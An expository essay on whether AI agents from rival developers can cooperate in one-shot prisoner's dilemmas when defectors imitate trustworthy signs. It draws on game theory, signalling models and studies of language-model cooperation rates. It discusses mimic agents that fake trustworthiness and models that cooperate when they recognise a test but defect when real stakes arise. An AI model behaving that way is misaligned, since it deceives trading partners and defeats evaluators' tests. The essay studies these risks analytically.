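# Cooperation among AI agents built by different developers when defectors can imitate trustworthy ones

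## Why agents from different developers meet as strangers

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or firm by searching, ordering, negotiating and paying. Economists call that person or firm the agent's principal. Agents have begun to deal with other agents as well as with people. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde imagines a future in which independently deployed agents buy services from one another and divide up work, although they come from different providers and serve users with different goals.

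Suppose a publisher's agent needs a manual translated by tomorrow, and a translation agency's agent offers to do it. One developer built the buyer and a rival built the seller. The two are strangers in the strict sense that they have never dealt with each other and don't expect to again. Each has to commit before it sees what the other does. The seller can deliver careful work or plausible junk, and the buyer has no time to check which. The buyer can let its payment stand or reverse it the day after. Neither can inspect the other's model weights, its owner's instructions or the logs of its earlier deals, because all of these are private.

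### The payoffs

Game theorists model a deal like this as a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here, cooperating means working carefully or paying honestly. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection is worth 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gains an extra G, and the exploited cooperator loses L.

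| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −L |
| Agent defects | 1 + G | 0 |

In most experiments, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and dividing by 2 gives 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, so G = 1 and L = 0.5. The worked examples that follow all use these values. Shifting every payoff by the same amount, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which choice has the higher payoff.

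If the buyer thinks the seller will cooperate with probability p, it expects to earn pG + (1 − p)L more by defecting than by cooperating. With the standard values, this advantage rises from 0.5 if the seller is certain to defect to 1 if the seller is certain to cooperate. In a single meeting, the buyer therefore earns more by defecting, however confident it is that a stranger will cooperate.

### Conditional cooperators, overt defectors and mimics

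Some agents cooperate anyway. A conditional cooperator cooperates with those it believes will cooperate and defects against the rest. A developer can train an agent to behave this way, or an owner can instruct it to. The policy's gains may also outweigh its losses if partners meet again or can see each other's records. An overt defector always defects and does not hide it (the economics papers call it a "bad type" or "commitment type"). A mimic is a defector that shows the signs or behaviour of a trustworthy agent until defecting is to its advantage.

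The damage a mimic does is easiest to see in a population. Suppose six in ten agents are conditional cooperators, the rest are defectors, and partners meet at random. If the defectors are overt, a conditional cooperator earns 1 with its own kind and 0 with defectors, for an average of 0.6, and the defectors earn nothing. If the defectors pass as trustworthy, the conditional cooperators cooperate with everybody and lose 0.5 each time they meet a defector, so their average falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each mimic earns 2 from every conditional cooperator it meets and averages 1.2, three times what the conditional cooperators earn.

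The problem gets worse as mimics become more common. Cooperating with every stranger earns p − (1 − p)L, where p is now the share of honest agents. This is negative when p is below L/(1 + L), or one third. An honest agent then does better to turn every stranger away, which means losing honest partners as well as avoiding mimics.

One observed defection is enough to expose an overt defector, but good behaviour does much less to clear a suspected mimic, because a mimic also behaves well while it waits to defect. Mimics also have an incentive to fake any sign that persuades conditional cooperators to cooperate.

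"Imitation" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two are easy to run together. A mimic copies the look of trustworthiness. A population can also copy success: owners see which agents earn most and switch to them. Tewolde notes that agents with higher payoffs may get copied, selected or used more often, and the usual model of this is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. With two strategies, the share p of the first changes at the rate

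p(1 − p) × (average payoff of the first − average payoff of the second).

With the numbers from the example, the conditional cooperators' share grows at a rate of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 against overt defectors, but changes at a rate of 0.24 × (0.4 − 1.2) = −0.192 against mimics, which means it shrinks. The defectors take the same action in both cases, so selection reverses direction only because the honest agents can't tell which agents are mimics.

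### What the outcome turns on

The argument so far assumes that the agents are strangers. Its bleak result depends on three assumptions about the setting, the first of which is that the same agents won't meet again. If the translation agency's agent expects to get next month's manual too, delivering junk today risks losing later orders. How large those orders must be to deter this depends on G and on how likely they are to come.

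The second is what each agent can see of the other's past. A buyer that can see a seller's last twenty deliveries can refuse to deal with it if it cheated somebody else, so a seller that defects may lose business with partners it has not met yet.

A buyer's memory and a seller's record are useful only if identities are stable. Neither helps against an agent that can return under a new name. An agent's owner can also keep the name but swap the model or rewrite its instructions, and then the record describes the previous agent.

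### What a different developer changes

Agents from different developers most obviously lack common training. Copying software is routine, so an agent may well face a near-copy of itself, as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out. It can then infer something about its partner's inclination from its own. Agents from rival developers have much less to go on. The paper also observes that two organisations' agents may have to run very different code, which would rule out the simplest scheme, cooperating only with an exact copy.

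Agents from different developers may also lack shared instructions. A single developer could tell all its agents to deal honestly with one another. Tewolde argues that in an open market, nobody can assume that every participant received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to give up payoff will survive strong pressure to earn more. The principals also compete. A developer with customers on both sides of a deal has some reason to stop its agents from cheating each other, since cheating would harm one of those customers, but it has less reason when it has a customer on only one side.

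The payoff table stays the same whoever built the agents. Defection still earns more in a single meeting, and good intentions on each side don't necessarily help. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower level sets the quality of the whole service. Both agents want nearly what the customer wants. They value overall quality, but the agent with the lower level also gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. At 7 and 7 each earns 9. Dropping to 6 earns 10, so one drops, then the other undercuts it, and so on down to 0 and 0, the only equilibrium. There each agent earns 2 and the customer gets the worst possible service.

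Coming from different developers does not by itself stop agents from cooperating, either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four open models for 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. At least among these four models, cooperation depended on the partner's conduct rather than its developer. Meta's Llama-3-70B and Alibaba's two larger Qwen2.5 models cooperated with one another in every round of every run when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning. Every pairing that included the small Llama-3-8B, which defects from the start, collapsed into mutual defection, even its pairing with Llama-3-70B, which is from the same developer.

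### How models behave without support

So what do language models do when nothing in the setting rewards cooperation? Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested pairs of models from four developers, one of each pair with explicit reasoning (a stretch of intermediate working before the answer) and one without. In their prisoner's dilemma both players start with 100 points. Option A gives the points to the partner, who receives double, and Option B keeps them. That works out at G = 1 and L = 1, a little harsher on the exploited side than the standard values. The prompt left any future interaction uncertain. Each model played 100 trials, and these are the numbers of cooperative choices:

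| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | with extended thinking: 96 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every row, with the largest drops at OpenAI and Google. Claude's cooperation barely fell, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. For agents that meet as strangers, the differences between developers may matter more than the differences between each developer's models with and without reasoning. At these rates, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent paired with a DeepSeek-V3 agent would hand over its points and get nothing back in about 97 out of 100 meetings.

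Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In this many-player version of the dilemma, members contribute points to a pot that the game doubles and splits equally. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and in groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. As in the population example, the defector earns more than its partners but lowers the group's earnings, and an owner who compares agents within a group will pick the defector.

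Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something similar in a longer game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a full group of seven, a player got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Models without explicit reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and no model without explicit reasoning ever contributed that little.

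However, that game did give agents some support for cooperating. Each round, they could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, and the better contributors mostly joined. Two of the five reasoning configurations were run only once because of cost. It is also too strong to say that reasoning models defect, since o3-mini at its medium setting contributed 11 tokens and never free-rode.

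It may also be out of date and too optimistic. In Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026), newer models defected almost every time in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning, though the prompts told each model to maximise its own points. An agent working for a paying customer may well get a similar instruction.

### How far to trust these games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons why cooperation between language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of how they would behave in real dealings. The prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about games, and the models have been trained on that writing. The games are also very simple, and models react strongly to how they are framed. Many models are not yet very good at pursuing a goal, so what looks like cooperation may be strategic incompetence.

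Framing can greatly change how often models cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and described the game in neutral terms. The three larger models that had cooperated every time then did so in only 36 to 52% of rounds. They had stayed at or near 100% under neutral framing with the old words, so the drop came from replacing the words. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed only the layout of the description of the agent's character. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by 76 percentage points, while another leading model's changed by 1. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), scaling payoffs down to a tenth increased defection, although it left G and L unchanged. Switching from English to Vietnamese often reversed which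 models did well.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate memory from calculation in twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models played an ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rule so that a player who refused got 40 points, so a model that works out its payoffs should refuse anything lower. Only one model set its threshold at 40, and it was the only one with reasoning training. Another accepted offers of 10 when it could have had 40. The study also included a prisoner's dilemma, where average cooperation ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model, and reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's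 cooperation by 58 percentage points.

We can therefore learn little about a model from its cooperation rate alone. Comparisons that change one feature of the setting while keeping the model and the wording fixed are more informative, but even their results may not hold for another model.

Even when a test is carefully worded, models sometimes behave differently if they recognise it. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers this risk especially high in scenarios that look nothing like ordinary use, and a textbook dilemma is one of those. A mimic that cooperates whenever it detects an experiment and defects once real money is at stake would get excellent results in all of these studies.

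## Visible signs of trustworthiness and how defectors copy them

Strangers who meet only once have no history to judge each other by, but each still sees something of the other before the deal. The translation agency's agent writes careful, courteous messages, and its profile may carry a certification badge and a promise that it checks all its work. The buyer can refuse the deal. Suppose that refusing is worth 0 to both sides, the same as mutual defection, and that the buyer always pays honestly if it deals. The buyer then only has to decide whether the signs are good enough to accept the deal.

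In the plain dilemma, agents must play even with an obvious defector. If they can refuse, a recognizable defector earns 0, while a recognizable cooperator earns 1 with every other recognizable cooperator. When the signs are accurate, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors even in a single meeting.

### Signs that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel guilty about cheating won't cheat even when nobody would find out, which looks like a handicap. But guilt and sympathy also show in blushes, in the voice and in facial muscles that few people can move at will. People with a conscience can therefore recognise one another and deal among themselves, and they can earn more together than they lose by passing up chances to cheat. The emotion has to be visible as well as restrain the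 person, because someone with a hidden conscience would give up the gains from cheating without being recognised as trustworthy.

Frank did not expect cheats to vanish, because reading a stranger takes effort, and that effort is wasted if nearly everyone is honest. As a made-up example, let q be the share of trustworthy agents, and suppose that close scrutiny is always accurate but lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 per meeting. An honest agent that scrutinises its partners earns q − 0.1. One that deals with everybody earns q − (1 − q)L, where L is the loss from dealing with a cheat. With L = 0.5, scrutiny is the better policy only when more than 20% of agents are cheats. As long as fewer than 80% are honest, agents scrutinise their partners, cheats find no partners and the honest share grows (provided it starts above 10%, so that agents who scrutinise earn a positive payoff). Above 80%, agents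 stop scrutinising and a cheat earns 2 from each honest partner, so cheats spread. The population settles at around 80% honest, with a permanent minority of cheats.

Scrutiny is fallible in practice. In *The problem of opportunity*, Goodman (2023) cites studies in which people detected fake versions of honest human signals, including laughter, accents and cooperative intent, about two-thirds of the time.

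Frank's argument relies on a display that its owner can't control, and language-model agents have no such display. Everything such an agent shows a partner is output, and whoever writes its instructions can ask for a different output.

### Green beards and secret handshakes

Biologists know this problem from the green-beard effect, which William Hamilton described in 1964 and Richard Dawkins later named. A green-beard gene would make its carriers grow a green beard, notice green beards on others and help whoever has one. Carriers help one another, so the gene spreads, even among animals that are otherwise unrelated. But a mutant can keep the beard and stop helping. It still receives help and gives none, so it spreads faster than the helpers. An AI agent's badge and its conduct are at least as easy to separate, since an owner can change the agent's instructions without changing its badge.

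In 1990, Arthur Robson worked out a version for games that he called the secret handshake. In a population where everyone defects and earns 0, a mutant appears that gives a new signal, cooperates with anyone who gives the same signal, and defects against everyone else. Against the old population it earns 0, as the others do, so it is at no disadvantage. With its own kind it earns 1. If 10% of agents use the handshake, they average 0.1 per meeting while everyone else averages 0, so the handshake users take over.

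Now a second mutant gives the handshake and defects. When these fakes make up 10% of a population of handshakers, each fake averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while an honest handshaker averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. The fakes spread until the handshake no longer predicts cooperation, and the population returns to mutual defection. A new signal could start the process again, so cooperation might return in bursts that each last until defectors copy the signal.

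Robson found that the handshake can permanently move a population to the better outcome in a coordination game, where each player wants to match what the other does. A faker gains nothing in such a game by giving the handshake and then acting differently. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the improvement is only temporary.

### Agents that learn which signs to trust

In the green-beard and handshake stories, agents know from the start which sign matters, but a buyer looking at an unfamiliar agent's profile has to work it out. In three computer models from sociology and economics, simulated agents can learn this.

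Macy and Skvoretz (1998), in *The Evolution of Trust and Cooperation between Strangers*, gave agents in a one-shot dilemma the option of refusing to play. An agent could judge a stranger by projection, assuming that others intended what it intended itself, or by detection, reading the stranger's signs. The rules for judging strangers evolved from a random start and had to survive aggressive strategies that feigned trustworthiness by copying its signs. Good rules for trusting strangers arose first among neighbours and then spread to outsiders through occasional contacts. Unlike people, agents from rival developers may have no neighbourhood in which to learn before they meet strangers.

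Neighbourhoods also matter in *Trust, cooperation, and market formation in the U.S. and Japan* (Macy and Sato, 2002), a study of why Americans seem readier to trust strangers than Japanese people are, although Japan has the more collectivist culture. The model has 1,000 agents in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. Each agent learns whether to cooperate, whether to trade locally or in an open market, and whether to judge partners by their signs or by whether they are newcomers. It learns from its own payoffs and by copying successful neighbours. If either partner distrusts the other, they do not trade.

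In the full market, an agent gets 0.7 from mutual cooperation, 1 from defecting on a cooperator, and −0.5 from being exploited. Mutual defection and refusal both give −0.2. After rescaling, G and L are each one third, which makes the dilemma milder than the standard one. Successful deals are worth less in smaller pools because an agent is less likely to find a suitable partner.

An agent's signal in this model follows from its character. Agents firmly committed to honesty or to cheating rarely send a misleading signal, while a wavering agent's signal is no better than chance. Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, concluded that defectors in the model can't fake a signal on purpose, and Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, confirmed it. They agreed that this rules out an arms race between deception and detection, which they left for later research.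 The model also treats honesty as a fixed trait, so no agent can be loyal to its neighbours and cheat in the market. An AI agent, however, could easily follow one policy towards its own developer's agents and another towards everybody else's.

The original result was that trust in strangers needs some mobility but not too much. Agents who never move meet few strangers and trust only their neighbours. With moderate mobility, they learn to read signs of trustworthiness and enter the market. If everyone moves all the time, too few agents are trustworthy for reading the signs to be worthwhile.

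Will and Hegselmann rebuilt Macy and Sato's model and found that moderate mobility raised trust, but they saw no collapse at high mobility. Will (2009) studied the original source code and reported in *Resolving a Replication That Failed* that it made newcomers wait one full round before updating their readiness to enter the market, which was probably unintended. Without that delay, mobility had no effect on trust in strangers. Macy and Sato replied that the effect returns if agents learn half as fast. Trust in strangers then nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2 and declined beyond that, whereas in the original model the decline started at 0.9. The effect of mobility shouldn't carry much weight as a finding because it depends so heavily on the learning rate, and Macy and Sato had already called their simulations existence proofs.

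The learning rule also favours cooperation. Will and Hegselmann calculated that an agent with a 1% chance of cooperating has a 20.8% chance after one round of mutual defection, because the payoff of −0.2 cuts its 99% chance of defecting by a fifth. Macy and Sato defended this as realistic for people, who do try something else after a bad result, and pointed out that agents also copy successful neighbours and face a new partner each round. But the rule keeps moving habitual defectors back towards cooperation, which an owner who has told its agent to defect has no reason to allow.

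*Evolution of cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Janssen, 2008) drops the assumption of one meaningful signal. Agents display several symbols, learn which ones help predict whether a partner is trustworthy, and can withdraw from a game that looks bad. Cooperation evolves at levels in line with experiments and survives a good deal of mutation and error. A defector has to match whichever symbols observers currently rely on, and observers can shift their attention when a symbol stops being predictive. The protection this gives depends on whether defectors or observers adapt faster. Software can change all its symbols between meetings, while a trading partner has to lose on some deals before it learns that a symbol has become unreliable.

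### How much copying a sign can stand

The effect of copying is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a share q of agents is trustworthy and all of them show a sign. A share m of the others copies it. An honest agent that deals only with partners who show the sign gains 1 with probability q and loses L with probability (1 − q)m. Dealing beats refusing when

q > (1 − q)mL.

With L = 0.5 and q = 0.3, if half of the untrustworthy agents copy the sign, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175, so the honest agent gains an average of 0.125 per meeting by dealing. If all of them copy it, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the honest agent loses an average of 0.05 per meeting. The honest agent breaks even at m = 0.3/0.35, or about 86%. A sign can therefore be worth following even when most of the agents that show it are mimics, as in the first case, where mimics make up 35 of every 65.

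But honest agents are not the only ones making money. At m = 0.5 a mimic earns 2 from each honest partner and 0 from other mimics, which averages 0.6 per meeting, nearly five times what an honest agent makes. Defectors without the sign earn nothing. The average over the whole population is 0.2475. Under replicator dynamics with more than two strategies, each group's share changes at a rate equal to its share times the difference between its own payoff and that average:

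| Group | Share | Payoff per meeting | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.125 | −0.037 |
| Mimics | 0.35 | 0.600 | +0.123 |
| Overt defectors | 0.35 | 0 | −0.087 |

So q falls while m rises, and both changes make the sign less reliable. The share of honest agents grows only while m is below q / [(1 − q)L + q(1 + G)], which here is 0.3/0.95, or about 32%. Between 32% and 86%, each honest agent still does better by following the sign than by refusing everybody, but the share of honest agents shrinks. Above the break-even point of 86%, honest agents do better to refuse everybody. The mimics then earn nothing either, and trade between strangers stops.

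The effect of m depends on whether it is each defector's chance of passing as honest or the share of defectors that always pass. Suppose observers catch fakes two-thirds of the time, as in the human studies that Goodman cites, and that every defector is equally likely to pass. Then m is one third for all of them, an average defector earns 2q/3, and honest agents do better if they start as more than a third of the population. Suppose instead that a third of defectors are excellent fakers who always pass and the rest always fail. At first, m and the average payoff are the same as before, but the excellent fakers earn 2q each and the rest earn nothing, so selection multiplies the excellent fakers and m rises. Software looks more like the second case, because owners can make exact copies of a display that works.

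### What makes a sign too expensive to fake

Economists and biologists both address copying with the idea of costly signalling, in which a sign must burden a cheat more than an honest agent. In Michael Spence's example from the job market, if studying is much harder for less able workers, employers can use a degree to identify able ones, even if the schooling teaches nothing useful. Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about animals with burdensome ornaments.

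Say the sign costs an honest agent c per meeting and a defector k. If everyone who shows it is honest, an honest agent earns 1 − c by showing it, so c has to be below 1. A defector that fakes it earns 1 + G − k, so faking is pointless if k is above 1 + G, which is 2 with the standard values. A smaller cost can still stop mimics from taking over. While mimics are rare, honest agents out-earn them if k − c is greater than G. If the sign costs honest agents 0.2, for example, it has to cost mimics more than 1.2 to keep them from spreading, and more than 2 to make every defector give up on it. (As mimics become common the required difference slides from G towards L, because honest agents then lose more often and mimics find fewer victims.)

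A sign that costs everyone the same never meets this condition. If k = c, the mimic keeps its full advantage of G. Raising the cost drives out honest agents first, because they stop buying the sign when it reaches 1, while mimics continue until it reaches 2. Expensive branding and large registration fees have this problem when every agent pays the same amount.

A badge deters defectors less when they can spread its cost over many deals. If it costs 100 to obtain and works in 1,000 deals, it adds only 0.1 to the cost of each. A human con artist can rarely make that many deals at once, but an agent's operator can do so cheaply by running more copies.

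An honest agent can earn a certificate from an evaluation by behaving as it always does, whereas a defector has to forgo the gains from defecting for as long as the test lasts. A defector that recognises the test loses only those gains, so the certificate may not be a reliable sign of trustworthiness.

### Mimics that cooperate because they have to

Goodman built three models of what happens when observers can sometimes see through a mimic and mimics know this. Each model adds one feature to the previous one. In all three, 100 agents meet in random pairs, without reputation, memory or choice of partner. Each agent gets 0.1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. When one agent defects on a cooperator, the defector gets 0.2 and the cooperator loses 0.1, so G and L are both 1. Cooperators also punish defectors, which lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.1 and the defector's by 0.4.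 Payoffs change an agent's chance of reproducing.

In a baseline run without punishment, defectors quickly took over. Goodman's first model adds punishment by cooperators who see exactly what every agent does and never cooperate with defectors. In the second, each agent has a score for mimicry and a score for sensitivity to mimicry. A mimic defects only if its mimicry score exceeds its partner's sensitivity score by a large enough margin. Otherwise, it cooperates in that meeting but still intends to defect in later ones. In the third model, a rare mutation makes mimics silent. When a silent mimic fools its partner, the defection goes undetected, so nobody punishes it. Silent mimics also join in punishing other defectors.

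| Model | Share of actions that were cooperative | Who was in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Open defectors | near 100% | almost only cooperators |
| Detectable mimics | median 82% (range 44–99%) | usually more defectors than cooperators |
| Silent mimics | median 60% (range 27–97%) | mostly silent mimics, soon after the first one appeared |

In the last row, nearly every agent was a defector by disposition, yet most of their actions were cooperative, because they cooperated when they met an agent too sensitive to fool. Goodman concludes that a high rate of cooperation may mean only that free riders haven't had an opportunity to defect, and that we shouldn't use the number of cooperative acts as a count of cooperators. The paper gives a human parallel from a 2007 experiment by Dana and colleagues. Players who could share a sum of money with a stranger were also allowed to pay 10% of it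 to leave without the stranger ever learning there had been anything to share, and just under half did so.

This makes track records of good behaviour less useful for choosing an agent to trade with, because a mimic would also build up a clean record with alert partners. But a buyer of a translation cares mainly about getting a decent one, and a mimic may deliver that if the buyer's agent is hard to fool.

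The exact percentages mean little because luck strongly affects which agents prosper. When agents reproduce, their offspring's chance of reproducing shifts at random by up to 0.4 in either direction, far more than most payoffs in the game, and the mimicry and sensitivity scores shift in the same way. Goodman also discusses whether silent defection would spread so easily if agents learned by imitating successful neighbours, since a silent defector looks like a cooperator and onlookers would copy its apparent cooperation instead of its defection. That protection is weak for AI agents, because owners can read their own agent's logs and see which behaviour made the money.

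### Defectors that pay to hide

*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models conditional cooperators, plain defectors and deceitful defectors. Conditional cooperators recognise a plain defector with probability p and then defect against it. They never recognise a deceitful defector, but its disguise reduces its payoff by γ in every meeting, whereas Goodman's mimics lose nothing by hiding. G and L both equal r, which measures how harsh the dilemma is.

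In a population where everybody can meet everybody, a deceitful defector earns 1 + r − γ against a conditional cooperator, while another cooperator would earn 1. Against another deceitful defector, it earns −γ, while a cooperator would earn −r. In both cases, deceit beats cooperation exactly when γ is less than r. This is the same condition as in costly signalling when honest agents lose nothing by showing the sign. If only plain and deceitful defectors are left, the plain ones win, because there is nobody to exploit and only the deceitful ones lose γ to a disguise. Plain defectors also beat cooperators, whatever their starting shares, if p is below r/(1 + r), which is 23% when r is 0.3 and would be 50% when r is 1. At a higher p, the winner between those two depends on their starting shares.

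When detection is good and disguise lowers a defector's payoff only slightly, cooperators beat plain defectors, plain defectors beat deceitful ones, and deceitful ones beat cooperators, much as in rock-paper-scissors. Szolnoki and Perc put the agents on a grid where each plays with its four nearest neighbours and sometimes copies a neighbour that does better. The three types then spread across the grid in waves, each replacing the type it beats.

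With r = 0.3 and perfect detection of plain defectors, raising the cost of disguise at first *increases* the share of deceitful defectors. The higher cost hurts them, which leaves more cooperators alive, but these cooperators then wipe out more of the plain defectors, the deceitful defectors' strongest competitors. A higher cost reduces deceit, as one would expect, only after the plain defectors have disappeared. Deceit dies out at a cost of about 0.4, whereas 0.3 would be enough in a population where everybody mixes.

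Better detection can similarly fail to increase cooperation. Catching more plain defectors reduces competition for deceitful ones, and over part of the range of detection rates the number of cooperators hardly changes. In the harsher dilemma, with r = 0.7, a moderate detection rate can leave only cooperators, but a higher rate can allow deceitful defectors to return.

I would not use these waves to forecast a real market of AI agents, because the grid is artificial and the assumption that nobody ever sees through a paid disguise is strong. Szolnoki and Perc note that if cooperators could see through it, its cost would just be a handicap. But I take the warning about detection seriously. A marketplace that screens out crude cheats will be left with the ones that pass the screening, and nobody can tell how many remain from the falling count of caught cheats.

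### Which signs sway language models

So far the observers have been equations and simple programs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models respond to. The models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as an investment game, with payoffs that rescale to the standard G = 1 and L = 0.5. The researchers told the models that the other player was a person from an online pool, but it was a script, and they varied three things about it.

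One sign was a label that described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. Another was the partner's strategy. A generous script always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating without letting the model come out ahead. The last was a picture of a face, shown after each round. A cooperative face smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the model, and a competitive face did the reverse.

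All three factors mattered to the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. They cooperated in 58.5% of rounds with partners labelled cooperative and 33.4% with those labelled competitive. The face alone raised cooperation from 43.6% to 54.6%. GPT-4o relied heavily on the label. Even after 19 rounds with a generous partner, it cooperated in the last round in at most 28% of runs if the partner was labelled competitive, and in at least 95% otherwise.

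The newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, responded much more to the partner's conduct. They cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The partner's face had no significant overall effect on their choices, although it still changed their predictions of the partner's behavior. In one run, Claude called its partner's regretful expression encouraging but defected anyway because the partner had just exploited it. The label still had some effect, with 61.9% cooperation for a cooperative label and 41.5% for a competitive one.

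A second game suggests why the older models were easier to sway. In it, cooperating gave the highest payoff whatever the partner did, so every cue was irrelevant. The older models still cooperated only about 60% of the time and kept reacting to labels and faces. The newer models, which had explicit reasoning, always cooperated. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in training and size, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

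The face is the easiest of these cues for a defector to copy, because it is just an image file. A label based on a questionnaire is almost as easy, because a defector can give the answers a cooperator would give. A label based on how an agent actually treated earlier partners would be harder to fake. Conduct is the hardest cue to fake, because a defector has to be generous to look generous. With these payoffs, it gives up 1 point every time it cooperates with a cooperator instead of exploiting it. It is encouraging that the newer models put the most weight on conduct.

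Unfortunately, conduct can't serve as a cue in a single meeting. In the first round the models had seen neither conduct nor a face, so they had only the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to defect first against a partner with a competitive label, then switch to cooperation if the partner proved generous. When the label was cooperative or unknown, the strategies that best fitted the newer models were ones that start by cooperating, so a mimic could have gained first-round cooperation just by avoiding a competitive label. However, the models knew that 19 more rounds were coming. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models nearly always defect when there is only one round, so a stranger may get less cooperation in a true single meeting.

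In the last round, by contrast, the agents had plenty of past conduct to judge by and no future rounds to protect. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 runs and GPT-5.2 defected in all 90. A partner that had seen GPT-5.2 cooperate until then would have had little warning before losing 1.5 points, which illustrates Goodman's point about opportunity.

Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, open-weight models in the same study, had the opposite weakness. They rarely cooperated with a partner labelled competitive, even if it was generous in every round. A defector that can't copy a trustworthy rival's reputation could still do well against such models by getting the rival labelled competitive.

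## Cooperation based on similarity or on reading the other agent's program

A defector can copy a badge, a face or a label and still defect, because its program determines how it acts. If the buyer's agent could read the program that runs the translation agency's agent before committing, it would have much better evidence than a badge, even if the two agents met only once.

### Programs that read each other

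Game theorists study agents that can read each other's programs using a model called a program game. Each owner submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program takes the other owner's program as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a program that never returns an answer can count as defecting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither owner can gain by submitting a different program.

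His best-known example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, each earns 1. If one owner changes even a single character, the other program defects, so the owner who made the change gets 0 by defecting or −0.5 by cooperating, and can't get the payoff of 2 for exploiting a cooperator. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection.

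CliqueBot also avoids the weakness of the green beard, which is that a mutant can keep the beard but stop helping. CliqueBot checks the other agent's entire program, so an agent that copies the program also copies the cooperation.

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the difference is harmless. If two developers write the same rule in different words, or one of them adds a comment, their programs defect against each other and both earn 0. Rival developers could agree on one text in advance, but that would exclude any honest developer who had not heard of the agreement.

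### Cooperating with a program that differs

Andrew Critch and colleagues (2022) proposed a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DupocBot searches all formal proofs up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, however innocent the other program's code looks.

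Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there is a short enough proof of X, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can therefore prove that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So there is a proof of X, both programs find it, and both cooperate. This approach does not require the two programs to have the same text.

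Proofs about realistic programs are hard to find. Critch and colleagues also defined CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Both programs fit in a few lines, but what happens when they play each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it. It is far harder to prove that a neural network with billions of weights will deliver a careful translation.

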